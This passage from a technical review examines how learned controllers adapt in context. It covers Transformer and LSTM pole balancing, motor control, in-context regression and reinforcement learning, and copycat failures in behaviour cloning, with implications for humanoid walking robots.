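A load estimate is unreliable when the robot's motion is ambiguous or the load is far outside the training range. Terrain memory fails if the camera never saw the place, if the stored record of it is lost or in the wrong position, or if someone has moved a plank since the robot passed. *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025) avoids relying on old images by pointing a depth sensor at the ground beneath the robot. The sensor would reveal a moved plank under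 the robot but would not help estimate a load.

Clearing the controller's history in an experiment would show the difference. A robot carrying a constant load could estimate the load again within a fraction of a second, because every step provides new evidence, but one about to walk backward over a gap would have no information about the gap until its foot came down over it.

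## Balancing poles of unknown mass and length

The controllers for Digit and Cassie could use their history for more than inferring hidden parameters, such as averaging out sensor noise. *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (Smith, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a Berkeley-led study, rules out most of these other uses. In the study, a causal Transformer learns to swing up and balance simulated poles whose masses and lengths are not in its input. The network receives exact positions and speeds at every step, so it has no noise to average out and no speeds to estimate. It also sets the force directly, without a PD controller that could compensate for a wrong command. If a longer history helps, it is most likely because it contains information about the pole's mass and length.

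### Two machines and an expert for each

A cart-pole is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it. The pole starts below the horizontal, and the controller can only push the cart left or right, 40 times a second. An acrobot is a two-link arm that hangs from a free joint and has a motor only at its elbow, like a gymnast on a bar who can bend only at the waist. The hidden parameters are the cart's mass and the pole's mass and length for the cart-pole, and the masses and lengths of the two links for the acrobot.

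The network learns from demonstrations. In each one, the machine first swings with no force applied, for 1.25 seconds on the cart-pole and 2 seconds on the acrobot. An expert controller that has the true parameters then takes over. It adds energy to the swing and, near the top, switches to a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which computes the force as a weighted sum of the position and speed errors. The expert plays the same role as a privileged teacher for a walking robot.

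The network has 12 layers and three output heads, which predict the expert's force u, the next state x and the expert's current mode c (swinging up or balancing). Its training loss adds up the errors of all three:

L = λᵤ‖û − u‖² + λₓ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ_c · CE(ĉ, c)

The hats mark predictions, the λs set the importance of each term, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct mode a low probability. Predicting the next state well requires information about the masses and lengths, so the second term encourages the network to extract it from the history.

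In a test, the network first receives N steps of free motion, then starts to push. After each push, the newest step enters the window and the oldest drops out. With N = 50 on the cart-pole, after 1.25 seconds the window contains only the network's own forces and their effects.

N therefore determines both how much free motion the network receives at the start and how far back it can read for the rest of the trial. If success rises with N, either could be the cause. An experiment could separate them by always supplying 50 steps of free motion and shortening the window only after the network takes over.

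### Free motion does not reveal the total mass

The free motion at the start is supposed to let the network identify the machine. On the cart-pole, it can never do so completely. With cart mass M, pole mass m, pole length l and force u, the pole's angular acceleration is:

θ̈ = [g sin θ − cos θ · (u + m l θ̇² sin θ) / (M + m)] / [l · (4/3 − m cos² θ / (M + m))]

With no applied force (u = 0), the cart mass M and pole mass m affect the motion of both cart and pole only through the ratio m / (M + m). A 2.0 kg cart with a 1.2 kg pole and a 2.9 kg cart with a 1.74 kg pole both have a ratio of 0.375. If the poles are equally long, the two systems move identically when unforced. But the second is 45% heavier in total, so it needs 45% more force for the same acceleration.

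The network can infer the total mass only by pushing and measuring the result, which it does from its first action onward. Some of the adaptation in this study must therefore happen during control, as it would on a walking robot, whose foot has to slip before the friction coefficient can be estimated.

### Results inside the training range

Smith and colleagues tested the cart-pole network on 100 random systems from each of three ranges. They compared it with a fixed controller, the expert with its parameters set to the average of the training range.

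| Cart-pole systems | Cart mass | Pole mass | Pole length | Success of fixed controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training range | 2.0 to 3.0 kg | 1.1 to 2.0 kg | 1.6 to 2.1 m | 78% |
| Easier, outside the range | 1.5 to 2.0 kg | 0.3 to 0.8 kg | 1.0 to 1.5 m | 0% |
| Harder, outside the range | 3.0 to 3.5 kg | 2.0 to 2.5 kg | 2.2 to 2.7 m | 20% |

Within the training range, the Transformer's success rate generally rose as context grew to 25 steps. The fully trained network reached 86% with 50 steps, only eight percentage points above a controller that does not adapt. With 100 systems per test, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

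The fixed controller's 78% also means that most of these systems don't require adaptation. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) calls such conditions overlapping, because a single robust policy can do reasonably well in all of them. In non-overlapping conditions, the best responses are incompatible. The simplest example is a machine whose motor commands may be reversed in sign, so the same command can have opposite effects.

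The acrobot is a better test of adaptation because a single fixed controller does much worse on it. The fixed controller balanced 26% of the acrobots inside the training range, while the Transformer reached 74% at the longest context. Smith and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the acrobot stayed near upright for at least three seconds. Even the expert failed in about a third of its attempts, and they removed those failures from the training data.

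### What success with one earlier step means

At context length 1, the window contains one earlier step besides the current state. From these, the network can work out at most two accelerations, the cart's and the pole's, which are not enough to determine three unknowns. Smith and colleagues conclude that a network that succeeds at this length has memorized a default behaviour that works on many systems, called a robust policy in work on walking robots.

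One step contains some information, because in a simulation without noise or applied force, two accelerations are enough to determine the pole's length and the mass ratio. But the network would not need these accelerations, since the fixed controller balances most of the cart-poles in the training range without information about the individual system.

The networks developed their default behavior during training. After 5,000 training steps, the cart-pole network could not balance any system at context length 1, although it succeeded with longer contexts. After 10,000 steps, it could balance some systems in all three ranges at that length. The acrobot network also failed completely at context length 1 after 25,000 steps but had some success after 300,000. Smith and colleagues interpret the early results as adaptation from context without memorization.

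The early zeros may also have occurred because the networks were rarely trained to act on so little history. They trained on stretches of 120 steps, in which only about one prediction in 120 has exactly one earlier step available. The test restricts these same networks to short windows, so it may exaggerate the value of history, as the truncation test on kitchen robots may. Training a network only on one-step windows would show how well a default behaviour can perform.

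A network can have both a default behavior and an ability to adapt, and more training can strengthen either. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) examines a model that predicts the motion of systems it did not train on. Early in training, the model's predictions stop improving after a certain amount of context. Later, the model makes better use of context, until it begins to overfit and its errors grow again.

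The number of systems in training seems to determine whether a network handles a new system by matching it to one it already knows or by learning its dynamics from the history. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, trained models to predict the motion of random cart-poles, but not to control them. A model trained on four cart-poles predicted those four well and new ones poorly. Its largest errors on new cart-poles were about the same as those from using the best-matching of the four systems, as if it could only recognize systems it had trained on. The same model did better on new cart-poles earlier in training.

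When the model was trained on thousands of systems from a wide range, its errors fell below those of the best-matching training system, so it must have done more than choose among known systems. It needed more than ten steps of context before it outperformed the model trained on four systems. Smith and colleagues drew the parameters of their training systems at random from a continuous range, which may be why further training improved their network's results outside that range instead of harming them.

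### Lighter and heavier machines than in training

With longer contexts, the Transformer did better on the easier systems, which had lighter carts and shorter, lighter poles, than on systems inside its training range. The fixed controller balanced none of the easier systems, so low inertia alone does not make a system easy for a controller tuned to heavier ones.

The expert's swing-up rule may explain why the fixed controller failed. Its energy formula implies that a pole has enough energy to reach the top if it passes the bottom at a speed of 2√(g/l). For the average length of 1.8 m, this is 4.7 rad/s. A pole of 1.25 m needs 5.6 rad/s, so the fixed controller stops adding energy too early. A pole of 2.45 m needs only 4.0 rad/s, so the fixed controller gives it too much energy. The extra energy takes the pole past the top and gives the balancing mode a chance to catch it. This would explain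 why the fixed controller did better on the "harder" systems.

The Transformer cannot have been imitating the average expert on the short poles, but it might have had a different default policy that pumps harder. The LSTM that Smith and colleagues trained for comparison balanced easier systems with a context of one step, so some policy with almost no history works on at least part of this range. The rise in success as context grows is therefore stronger evidence of adaptation than the Transformer's lead over a controller that scored zero.

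On the harder systems, only the fully trained Transformer had much success. It beat the fixed controller's 20% success rate, but its own rate fell at the longest context, 50 steps. Smith and colleagues suggest that the extra context contained misleading correlations, and that the resulting errors matter more on systems that are hard to balance.

The ideal Bayesian learner described at the start of this reference would not show this drop. It would settle on the longest pole in its training range, which is a better guess than the average. More history should then help a little or make no difference. So the network was probably not behaving like an ideal learner with a limited range. Perhaps its output became erratic when many steps in a row looked unlike its training data. The forces it had already applied, which soon fill the window, may also have caused errors. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion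 Policies with Long Context Lengths* reports a similar split in policies trained on demonstrations, where longer contexts improved predictions on recorded data but sometimes worsened control.

On acrobots outside the training range, the Transformer's success rate was only 22% with 50 steps of context, compared with 1% for the fixed controller. These acrobots had longer links and a lighter first link, but the second link's mass was still in the training range. Success on new machines thus depended heavily on how they differed from the training set, so a single success rate for all unseen systems would have been misleading.

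By contrast, *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) trained one Transformer to imitate LQR controllers for many linear systems, including a robot with two arms. On recorded data, the network's error hardly decreased once the window exceeded 12 steps. To control an unfamiliar type of system, such as a vibrating beam, the network still needed fine-tuning, which changes its weights.

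### The LSTM did about as well

Smith and colleagues trained an LSTM with the same data, loss and three outputs as the Transformer. In each test, they rebuilt the LSTM's memory state from the same sliding window that the Transformer received, so both networks had the same history. The comparison with LocoFormer's GRU did not ensure this.

| Test | Short context | 50 steps of context |
|---|---|---|
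| Cart-pole, training range | LSTM better | Transformer better |
| Cart-pole, easier systems | LSTM better | Transformer better |
| Cart-pole, harder systems | No clear ranking reported | LSTM better |
| Acrobot, training range | LSTM equal or better beyond one step | LSTM equal or better |
| Acrobot, outside the range | LSTM better | Transformer better (22% against 14%) |

The LSTM's lead on the cart-pole at context length 1 must come from better default behavior, since the history contains so little. The Transformer gained more as the context grew, perhaps because it is better at using history, or perhaps only because it had more room to improve.

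On unfamiliar acrobots, the Transformer succeeded on 11 of 50 systems and the LSTM on 7, a difference well within chance. Calculated from the layer sizes, the LSTM has about 21 million weights and the Transformer about 9 million, which may help explain the LSTM's stronger default. Smith and colleagues conclude that the two perform similarly overall, and these results don't suggest that adapting in context requires a Transformer.

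Transformers have a clearer lead when the task is to predict motion. In *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025), a causal Transformer was a more accurate substitute for a physics simulator than a GRU or an LSTM. Wang and colleagues' long-context model predicted the view in unfamiliar mazes more accurately than an LSTM-based model. A controller may not need such accurate predictions, because it can correct its errors at the next step.

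A recurrent network far smaller than either of Smith and colleagues' networks can control real machines. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 teachers in simulation, each for a different quadcopter, and then trained one recurrent network with 2,084 weights to imitate them all. It flew ten real quadcopters weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg. A linear probe could predict the ratio of thrust to weight from the network's memory state, accounting for 95% of the variation. Like the cart-pole's total mass, this ratio affects motion only when the motors apply force.

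Eschmann and colleagues switched the network on in mid-air at 4.5 m/s, with an empty memory, and it brought the quadcopter under control, though a robust policy might have done so too. In simulation, they tried a quadcopter with a ratio of about 12, although training had stopped at 5. The network kept it stable but held the wrong height. When they capped the ratio at 5, the same quadcopter flew very accurately, so the large height error came from leaving the training range.

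### Demonstrations without disturbances

During the balancing phase of each demonstration, Smith and colleagues added small random disturbances to the machine's state, and the expert corrected for them. They also trained a cart-pole network on demonstrations without disturbances. With 50 steps of context, this network succeeded in 5% of trials inside the training range, compared with 86% for the network trained with disturbances. With shorter contexts, its success rate never exceeded 2%.

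An undisturbed expert brings the pole upright and then has almost nothing to do, so its demonstrations contain few examples of a pole that leans slightly and needs correction. The network's small errors soon produce such leans. Without correction, the lean of an average pole near the top doubles about every 0.3 seconds, and the network enters states for which it has no examples.

Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) proved that a better learning algorithm cannot always solve this problem. For some systems that are stable only under the expert's control, the imitator's error over T steps is at least of the order of

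Cᵀ · (error on the expert's own demonstrations), with C > 1

whatever algorithm it uses. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, start from this result and prove that adding random noise while the expert acts avoids the exponential growth, because the demonstrations then cover the directions in which errors would grow. The noise can have a fixed size, and the expert does not have to come back later to correct the imitator's mistakes.

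A low success rate in a test of adaptation can reflect poor balancing rather than a failure to identify the pole. The network trained without disturbances, with its 5% success rate, may have identified each pole correctly but been unable to keep it upright. The head that predicts the next state could help distinguish these explanations. If its predictions improve with more history while the pole still falls, the network is probably inferring the mass and length but cannot balance the pole.

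### Real motors

Two studies tested the same idea on real hardware, though on the simpler problem of controlling a spinning motor. In *Learning Nonlinear Systems In-Context*, Jian, Dai and Yu (2026) used a Transformer to supply a motor's feedforward current, a command computed in advance from the desired speed. An ordinary feedback loop then corrected the remaining error.

Jian and colleagues first trained the Transformer on 18,000 synthetic systems, some linear filters and others with features such as saturation and friction. It learned to predict a system's output for one input from a recording of that system's output for another. They then fine-tuned a single layer on a few recordings from two real motors with five loads. After that the weights stayed fixed, and the model received one recording from each new setup as a prompt. The most useful prompt was a chirp, in which the motor's speed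 oscillates over a wide range of frequencies.

They applied the predicted current to the motor and measured how far its speed deviated from a target that rose or fell steadily. The table gives the root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

| Controller | New load, brushless motor | New load, stepper motor | New stepper motor | Motor driving a slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 1.36 | 1.74 | 1.91 | 3.64 |
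| With physics-based feedforward | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 1.70 |
| With the Transformer's feedforward | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1.13 |

The first two columns show a mild test, because the new load was inside the range used for fine-tuning. The Transformer was also fine-tuned separately for the slide, with no load and with a heavy load, before being tested with a light one. The new stepper motor provides the best evidence for in-context adaptation, because the Transformer could distinguish it from the two motors it had been trained on only by using the prompt. The Transformer matched the physics-based method on this new motor.

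The model seems to have carried over from simulation a fairly general ability to predict a system's behaviour from one example. A version trained only on linear synthetic systems did almost as well on the real slide, with an error of 1.17, even though the slide is more complicated. But the results don't show how much the prompt contributed. A typical current for this kind of motor might also have reduced the error, with the feedback loop correcting the rest. Jian and colleagues could check this by prompting the model with a recording from the wrong motor.

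In *In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Speed Estimation of BLDC motors*, Colombo, Busetto and colleagues (2025) trained a small Transformer on 1,000 simulated runs to estimate a motor's speed from a tenth of a second of voltages and currents. They then tested it, without fine-tuning, on a real motor with five different disks on its shaft. Four disks had inertias within the training range, and the lightest disk's was slightly below it.

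For four of the disks, the Transformer estimated the motor's speed more accurately than a Kalman filter, a standard estimator based on the motor's equations. For the fifth, the two were about equally accurate. The Transformer achieved this even though Colombo and colleagues had calibrated a separate Kalman filter for each disk using real data. Its errors were noticeable at the start, before its window contained enough data. It only estimated the speed, and a controller with a speed sensor ran the motor, so wrong estimates did not affect the motion.

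### A clean test on a walking robot

A walking robot cannot hang limp for a second, but it can begin each trial with a standard routine, such as marching in place while shifting its weight at several speeds. This would serve the same purpose as the chirp and would also reveal a load's mass, because the robot's motors push throughout. Every trial would then start with the same kind of evidence, which none of Digit's outdoor walks provided.

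The test should use conditions in which no single gait works well. A 5 kg load on either the left or the right side would work well if the robot's sensors can't detect the load and each side requires a different correction. To find out how well one gait can do, researchers would train a separate policy on one-step windows rather than use a fixed controller with average parameters.

They could then swap the histories, as proposed for Digit, and check whether the resulting change is correct. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, did this with a robot arm that has to return a block to its original tray. In simulation, they gave the policy two different histories with the same current input. The action changed in all 64 pairs, but the policy chose the correct tray for both histories under every random seed in only 20 of them. In a related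 task, every action changed, but both histories led to the same choice.

For the walking robot, a specialist trained for each load could provide the reference, as the expert does for the cart-pole. At the moment of the swap, researchers would compute both specialists' actions and check whether the adaptive policy moves from one toward the other. They would then simulate each action under both loads to see whether it helps. Zhang and colleagues also include a control in which the histories differ only in irrelevant movements. For the robot, these histories could be two recordings with the same load but different marching rhythms. If swapping these recordings changed the robot's actions as much as moving the load did, the policy would be responding to something other than the load.

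Finally, researchers would test loads lighter than those in training separately from heavier ones, since the cart-pole network did well in one direction and poorly in the other. The choice of conditions also determines whether the test is feasible on hardware. Reliably detecting an improvement from 78% to 86% would take about 360 trials per controller, far more than any of the walking studies ran on a real robot. If the best single gait failed almost every time and the adaptive policy usually succeeded, ten trials each would be enough.

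## Regression and small decision problems, where the reach of in-context learning can be measured

In toy problems, researchers choose the exact set of training tasks and can calculate the right answer to a new one, so they can measure how far in-context learning reaches beyond training. The robot experiments give only hints of this, because it is hard to know how far a patch of wet grass lies outside a walking robot's training range, and nobody can compute the best action on it.

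### Inferring a line from two points

For in-context linear regression, a network reads pairs of numbers (x, y) from an unknown line, then predicts y for a new x. Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (3, 6) and the query is x = 4. The line through these points is y = 2x, so the answer is 8. The next prompt may come from a line with a slope of −0.5, so the network cannot rely on one slope stored in its weights. It has to infer the slope from the pairs, much as a controller has to infer a load from its record of commands and joint angles.

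If every training line had a slope of −0.5, 1 or 2, the network could either check which of the three fits the pairs or learn a rule for computing any slope. Both strategies give 8 in the example. But if the pairs come from a line with a slope of 5, a network that only checks the three training slopes picks 2, the nearest, and outputs 8, while a network that learned the rule outputs 20.

Experiments usually have several inputs:

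y = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The vector w defines the task. Without noise, d pairs are generally enough to calculate w by least squares, the standard method, which picks the w with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Earlier work focused on the number of training tasks. As Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) recount in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that a Transformer trained on few tasks only memorizes them, but that it handles new tasks once the number of training tasks passes a threshold. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift in several settings, including regression. Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, so their experiments did not show what happens in a region that training left out.

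### Training on part of a sphere

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) gave every task vector a length of 1, so the tasks lay on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained only on tasks within an angle φ of a fixed direction. At 15°, all the training tasks are similar, and at 180° they cover the whole sphere. The angle measures how varied the tasks are, separately from how many there are, since even a million tasks can all lie within 15° of the fixed direction.

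They trained 12 Transformers, one for each φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, with 50 pairs per prompt. They tested each network in narrow bands at increasing distance from the centre of the training region. The farthest band began at 175°, where a task is almost the opposite of the central training task.

Networks trained with φ below about 120° did well inside the training region and worse outside it. Above that angle, the error was low and nearly the same in every direction, including directions not used in training. With noise of variance 0.25 added to y, the transition moved to about 135°.

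In ten dimensions, a 120° region contains about 94% of the sphere, because most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. But coverage alone does not determine the threshold. It stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where a region of that angle covers only 75% of the sphere. The threshold was also near 120° for networks with two, three and ten layers.

The trained Transformers did much better here than an ideal Bayesian learner would, because they had not learned the ideal solution for their training tasks. An ideal learner cannot infer a task outside its training range, just as the earlier one could not estimate a load above 3 kg. For a task at 175° and a training region of 120°, the nearest task it could infer is 55° away. Its squared error would be 2 − 2 cos 55° ≈ 0.85, only slightly better than the error of 1 from always answering zero.

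Within their training region, specialized networks beat the networks that generalized everywhere when the prompt contained only a few pairs. The specialized networks also beat least squares in these cases, because training had already biased them toward likely answers. The general networks performed about as well as least squares, which needs ten pairs to determine a task in ten dimensions.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048, training 480 networks in total. With few tasks, the networks mostly failed even on new tasks inside the training region. With many similar tasks, they succeeded only inside that region. They needed both many tasks and a wide training region to succeed everywhere.

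The threshold angle depends on the problem. It was about 135° for a classification task. When the task was to imitate a small neural network, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how Goddard and colleagues sampled that network's parameters.

### Recognizing a known task or learning a rule

Cagnetta and Christensen explain when training favours each strategy, using a problem that amounts to predicting rolls of loaded dice. There are D different dice with K faces each, and every training sequence contains T rolls of one die. For a die that it has never seen, the best prediction is:

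chance of a face = (times it has come up + 1) / (rolls so far + K)

If a six-sided die has shown four sixes in ten rolls, adding one to each face's count gives a probability of 5/16, or 31%, for another six. The rule works for any die. A specialized network instead estimates which of the D training dice produced the rolls. Its predictions are more accurate for those dice but can be badly wrong for others.

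The rule is simpler, and the amount of data needed to learn it does not depend on the number of dice, D. Specializing requires learning the faces of every die. Cagnetta and Christensen calculate that after N training sequences of T rolls each, even an ideal learner's remaining error is about DK / (2NT), where K is the number of faces per die. The total number of rolls, NT, therefore has to be much larger than DK, which is 16,384 for 512 dice with 32 faces.

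As predicted, Transformers trained on this problem first improved on both old and new dice. With more training data, they specialized, and their error on new dice rose again. More data from a fixed set of training tasks can therefore make a network worse at new tasks, though a larger set delays this.

A single network can also use both strategies. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained networks on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the prompts, and many rare ones. In regression, suppressing the part of the networks' internal activity that represented the common tasks removed 84% of the benefit of context on those tasks but had almost no effect on new tasks. Suppressing another part removed 85% of the benefit on new tasks but only 3% on the common ones.

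This is stronger evidence than the clusters in Digit's activations, because the intervention shows that the network used the information it represented. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a related test on a network that predicts random sequences. Replacing the network's internal summary of one sequence with its summary of another made it predict as if its input were the second sequence.

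### New mixtures, new directions and new inputs

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove a more exact condition for a one-layer Transformer with linear attention, which omits the softmax. The network can solve any task in the span of its training tasks, meaning any task built by scaling and adding them. For example, if some training tasks depend only on x₁, such as y = 3x₁, and others only on x₂, such as y = −2x₂, the network can solve y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ even though no training task combines the two inputs.

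Outside the span, a longer prompt does not remove the error. If the test tasks are tilted away from the span by an angle θ, the average squared error approaches:

error = q · sin²θ + σ²

Here q is the number of dimensions that training covered and σ² is the noise variance. At 30°, the network fails to predict a quarter of the non-noise variation in y. At 90°, it does no better than always predicting zero. A six-layer GPT-2 network with ordinary attention showed the same pattern in experiments.

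Kwon and colleagues propose that the span explains why in-context learning can appear to work outside its training distribution. The span cannot fully explain the 120° threshold, because even a 15° region spans all ten dimensions, and networks trained on it failed elsewhere. The theorem assumes unlimited prompt length and a one-layer linear network, which has little room to specialize. Being in the span is necessary in this theory, but a larger network may need much more variety in training before it uses a general rule.

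In these experiments, the tasks changed but the inputs x kept the same distribution. Adapting to a change in the inputs can be harder. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, study a one-layer Transformer that finds earlier inputs matching the query and copies their y values. It learns to match inputs only along the directions it trained on. If the test inputs are all perpendicular to the training inputs, its attention spreads evenly over the prompt and its prediction is no better than a random guess.

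### Improving a policy in context

A regression network only has to predict, whereas a controller's actions also determine what it observes next. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, prove that a fixed Transformer can carry out SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning method. SARSA estimates the future reward of an action as c · φ, where φ is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and c is a vector that learning adjusts. After n steps, it updates c as follows:

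new c = c + (α/n) · Σ δᵢ φᵢ, with δᵢ = rᵢ₊₁ + γ c · φᵢ₊₁ − c · φᵢ

Here r is the reward, α the step size and γ the discount factor. The surprise δ is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next action, minus the old estimate. If the old estimate is 0.4, the reward is 1, the next estimate is 0.5 and γ is 0.5, then δ = 1 + 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.85, so SARSA raises the estimate.

Liang and Lai represent each step as a column of the prompt containing φᵢ, γφᵢ₊₁ and the reward, and they put c in the last column. They choose the query and key matrices so that the attention score between the last column and column i equals δᵢ. The value matrix supplies αφᵢ. Multiplying the scores by these values and averaging gives exactly the SARSA update, so a single layer of linear attention can compute it.

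An ordinary program then uses the new c to choose the next 20 actions, with some random exploration, and puts the results into the next prompt. Anything learned more than 20 steps ago is kept only in c, which works like the memory state of a recurrent network.

Liang and Lai also prove that training converges to these weights if it starts close enough to them, the rewards and descriptions are bounded, and the steps and values of c in the training problems vary in every direction that the update uses. The network is trained to copy the updates of a SARSA program, so it does not discover the method on its own.

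After training on 100 random problems with nine states and four actions, a network earned an average return of 0.30 on new problems, compared with 0.42 for SARSA. After 5,000 training problems, it reached 0.41, and its weights matched the theoretical construction almost perfectly.

Liang and Lai then tested it on a three-by-three grid with a cliff in the middle. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. If it falls off the cliff, it loses 1 point and returns to the start. In training, any state could lead to any other, whereas on the grid the agent can only move to neighbouring squares. After 100 updates, or 2,000 steps of experience, they froze c and measured the average number of steps to the goal over 32 episodes.

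| Controller | Steps to goal |
|---|---|
| Transformer with fixed weights | 4.56 |
| SARSA | 4.56 |
| Best possible policy | 4.50 |
| Random actions | 52.84 |

The Transformer found a shortest safe path on a type of problem it had not been trained on. This is good evidence that it learned the update rule, though the test covers only one small grid. The grid also had to fit the network's input format, which describes each combination of state and action with 36 numbers.

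Networks with softmax attention, the type used in Digit's controller, did not learn the rule in this experiment. After training on 5,000 problems, their returns were 0.11 with one attention head and 0.14 with two, compared with 0.40 for linear attention. Liang and Lai point out that a softmax head cannot represent the update exactly. Deeper networks might approximate it better.

### Proofs for ordinary attention

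Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Linear Attention* that a Transformer with softmax attention can estimate how much reward a fixed policy will earn from each state, though it does not improve the policy. Each layer performs one round of updates, so a deeper network gives a more accurate estimate.

The proof assumes that the history includes every state, and that more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention weight falls on earlier visits to that same state. For γ = 0.9, this threshold is 95%. The attention condition is plausible when there are a few clearly different states, but hard to meet when states blend gradually into one another, as a walking robot's postures do.

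*One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement of separate states. Attention measures how similar two states are, and the network estimates a state's value from similar states in its history. One set of weights can serve different domains if a single similarity measure suits them all. For simulated robot arms, models transferred among four domains, including placing objects on a shelf and sliding a plate. They failed on pressing a button, which needed a very different setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance. This work also covers only the evaluation of fixed policies.

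### What may carry over to walking

None of these results comes from a legged robot, so any conclusion about walking is an inference. Several of their assumptions clearly do not hold for walking.

The sag of a loaded joint is proportional to the load, so a small part of the control problem is linear regression. Contact with the ground is not linear, since the friction coefficient matters only once a foot slips. The inputs also change with the task. A heavy load, for example, alters the robot's posture and therefore most of its sensor readings, so the new task brings the kind of input shift that Deng and colleagues studied. Digit's tokens always have the same format, but their contents may not resemble the training data.

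The toy problems are also stationary, since every pair in a regression prompt comes from the same task. When a robot steps from a trail onto sand, its window contains evidence from both surfaces for a while. The agent on the grid could also fall off the cliff repeatedly while it learned. At 50 decisions a second, a robot would take only 40 seconds to complete the agent's 2,000 steps, but repeated falls would be unacceptable for a humanoid. The proofs of policy improvement are therefore more relevant to LocoFormer, whose memory lasts across falls, than to a controller that has to stay upright using a third of a second of history.

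The importance of variety in training is more likely to carry over, because variety also mattered in nonlinear problems. If the effects of a heavy load and a slope roughly add up, a controller trained on each separately might handle both together. By the same reasoning, it is unlikely to handle soft ground if nothing in training had a similar effect. The dice results also support the usual practice of drawing new hidden parameters for every simulated trial, so that the network has no fixed set of worlds to memorize.

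These results give less reason to expect adaptation to heavier loads. A new direction in the sphere experiment corresponds to a different kind of effect, whereas a load of 15 kg after training on 3 kg is a larger amount of the same effect. Goddard and colleagues found that networks trained on tasks of length 1 could also solve shorter ones, but they do not report the same success for longer ones.

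A steady horizontal pull on a robot would be a closer match, because its direction can change while its strength stays the same. Engineers could train one group of policies with pulls within 30° of straight ahead, another within 60°, and so on, then test them all with a pull from behind. Walking would have a similar transition if policies with history, but not those without it, succeeded once the training angle passed some value below 180°.

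Varied training probably has drawbacks for walking too, as RMA's wide training range may have had on TRON1. The regression results suggest one reason, since the general networks did worse than specialized ones when they had few examples, and a robot that has just stepped onto oil has only a few informative readings.

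## Controllers trained on demonstrations, which can mistake their own actions for evidence

A controller that learns from demonstrations trains on histories in which every past action came from the demonstrator. Once it runs a robot, the past actions in its window are its own. This change happened for both the pole-balancing network and the Digit controller that learned from recorded walks. It can lead a network to repeat its last action, or to treat an action it chose by chance as information about the world.

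### Repeating the last action

Suppose a recording shows a driver waiting at a red light for ten seconds and then driving for ten. At ten frames a second, the driver's action differs from the previous one in only one of 200 frames. A network that always repeats the last action would predict about 99.5% of the actions correctly, but a car it controlled would never leave the light.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the network can recover the last action from its input. The input doesn't have to list past actions, because two successive camera images show whether the car is moving.

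To look for copying, Wen and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts on six simulated control tasks. Each network received the joint positions from two successive time steps, without speeds. They then trained another network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with a squared error about 3 to 39 times smaller. Imitators with more predictable actions also tended to earn less of the expert's reward. One two-legged walker kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

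Predictable actions alone do not prove copying, because a robot that has fallen or is standing still also produces monotonous actions. Wen and colleagues got better evidence by testing a remedy. They trained an opponent network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal features, while training the features to make this difficult. The opponent also received the correct next action, so the training did not push the features to lose information that both actions share. On a hopping task, the remedy raised the imitator's reward from 293 to 683 even though its error on recorded data became about ten times larger, so accuracy on recordings was a poor guide to how well the robot hopped.

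The full method also limits how much information the features can carry. The table compares its rewards with those of DAgger, a method in which the expert labels states that the imitator itself reaches.

| Training | Two-legged walker | Running robot | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observation | 363 | −38 | 275 |
| Two observations | 592 | 820 | 293 |
| Two observations, full anti-copying method | 1,296 | 1,250 | 1,086 |
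| DAgger with 1,000 expert labels | 2,170 | 1,270 | 1,120 |
| Expert | 2,428 | 1,336 | 1,780 |

A test on a simulated drone shows copying more directly. In *Aero-VPA*, Yeonseok Lee (2026) trained a network to fly through forests by imitating an expert that had privileged information. The network's inputs included camera images, the goal, the drone's velocity and the last velocity command. The network's median error was 0.02 m/s on recorded flights held out from training, yet it completed none of its 60 missions.

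Lee then replaced one input at a time with its value from another moment. Replacing the image or goal changed the network's command by only 0.01 m/s, while replacing the previous command changed it by 0.85 m/s, so the network was barely using its camera to fly. When Lee removed the previous command from the input and retrained the network, it copied the measured velocity instead.

### The prize and the frog

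*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different failure, called self-delusion, that can affect even a perfect model of the demonstrations. It occurs only when the demonstrator has information that the imitator lacks, such as the floor's friction, which a privileged teacher receives as input.

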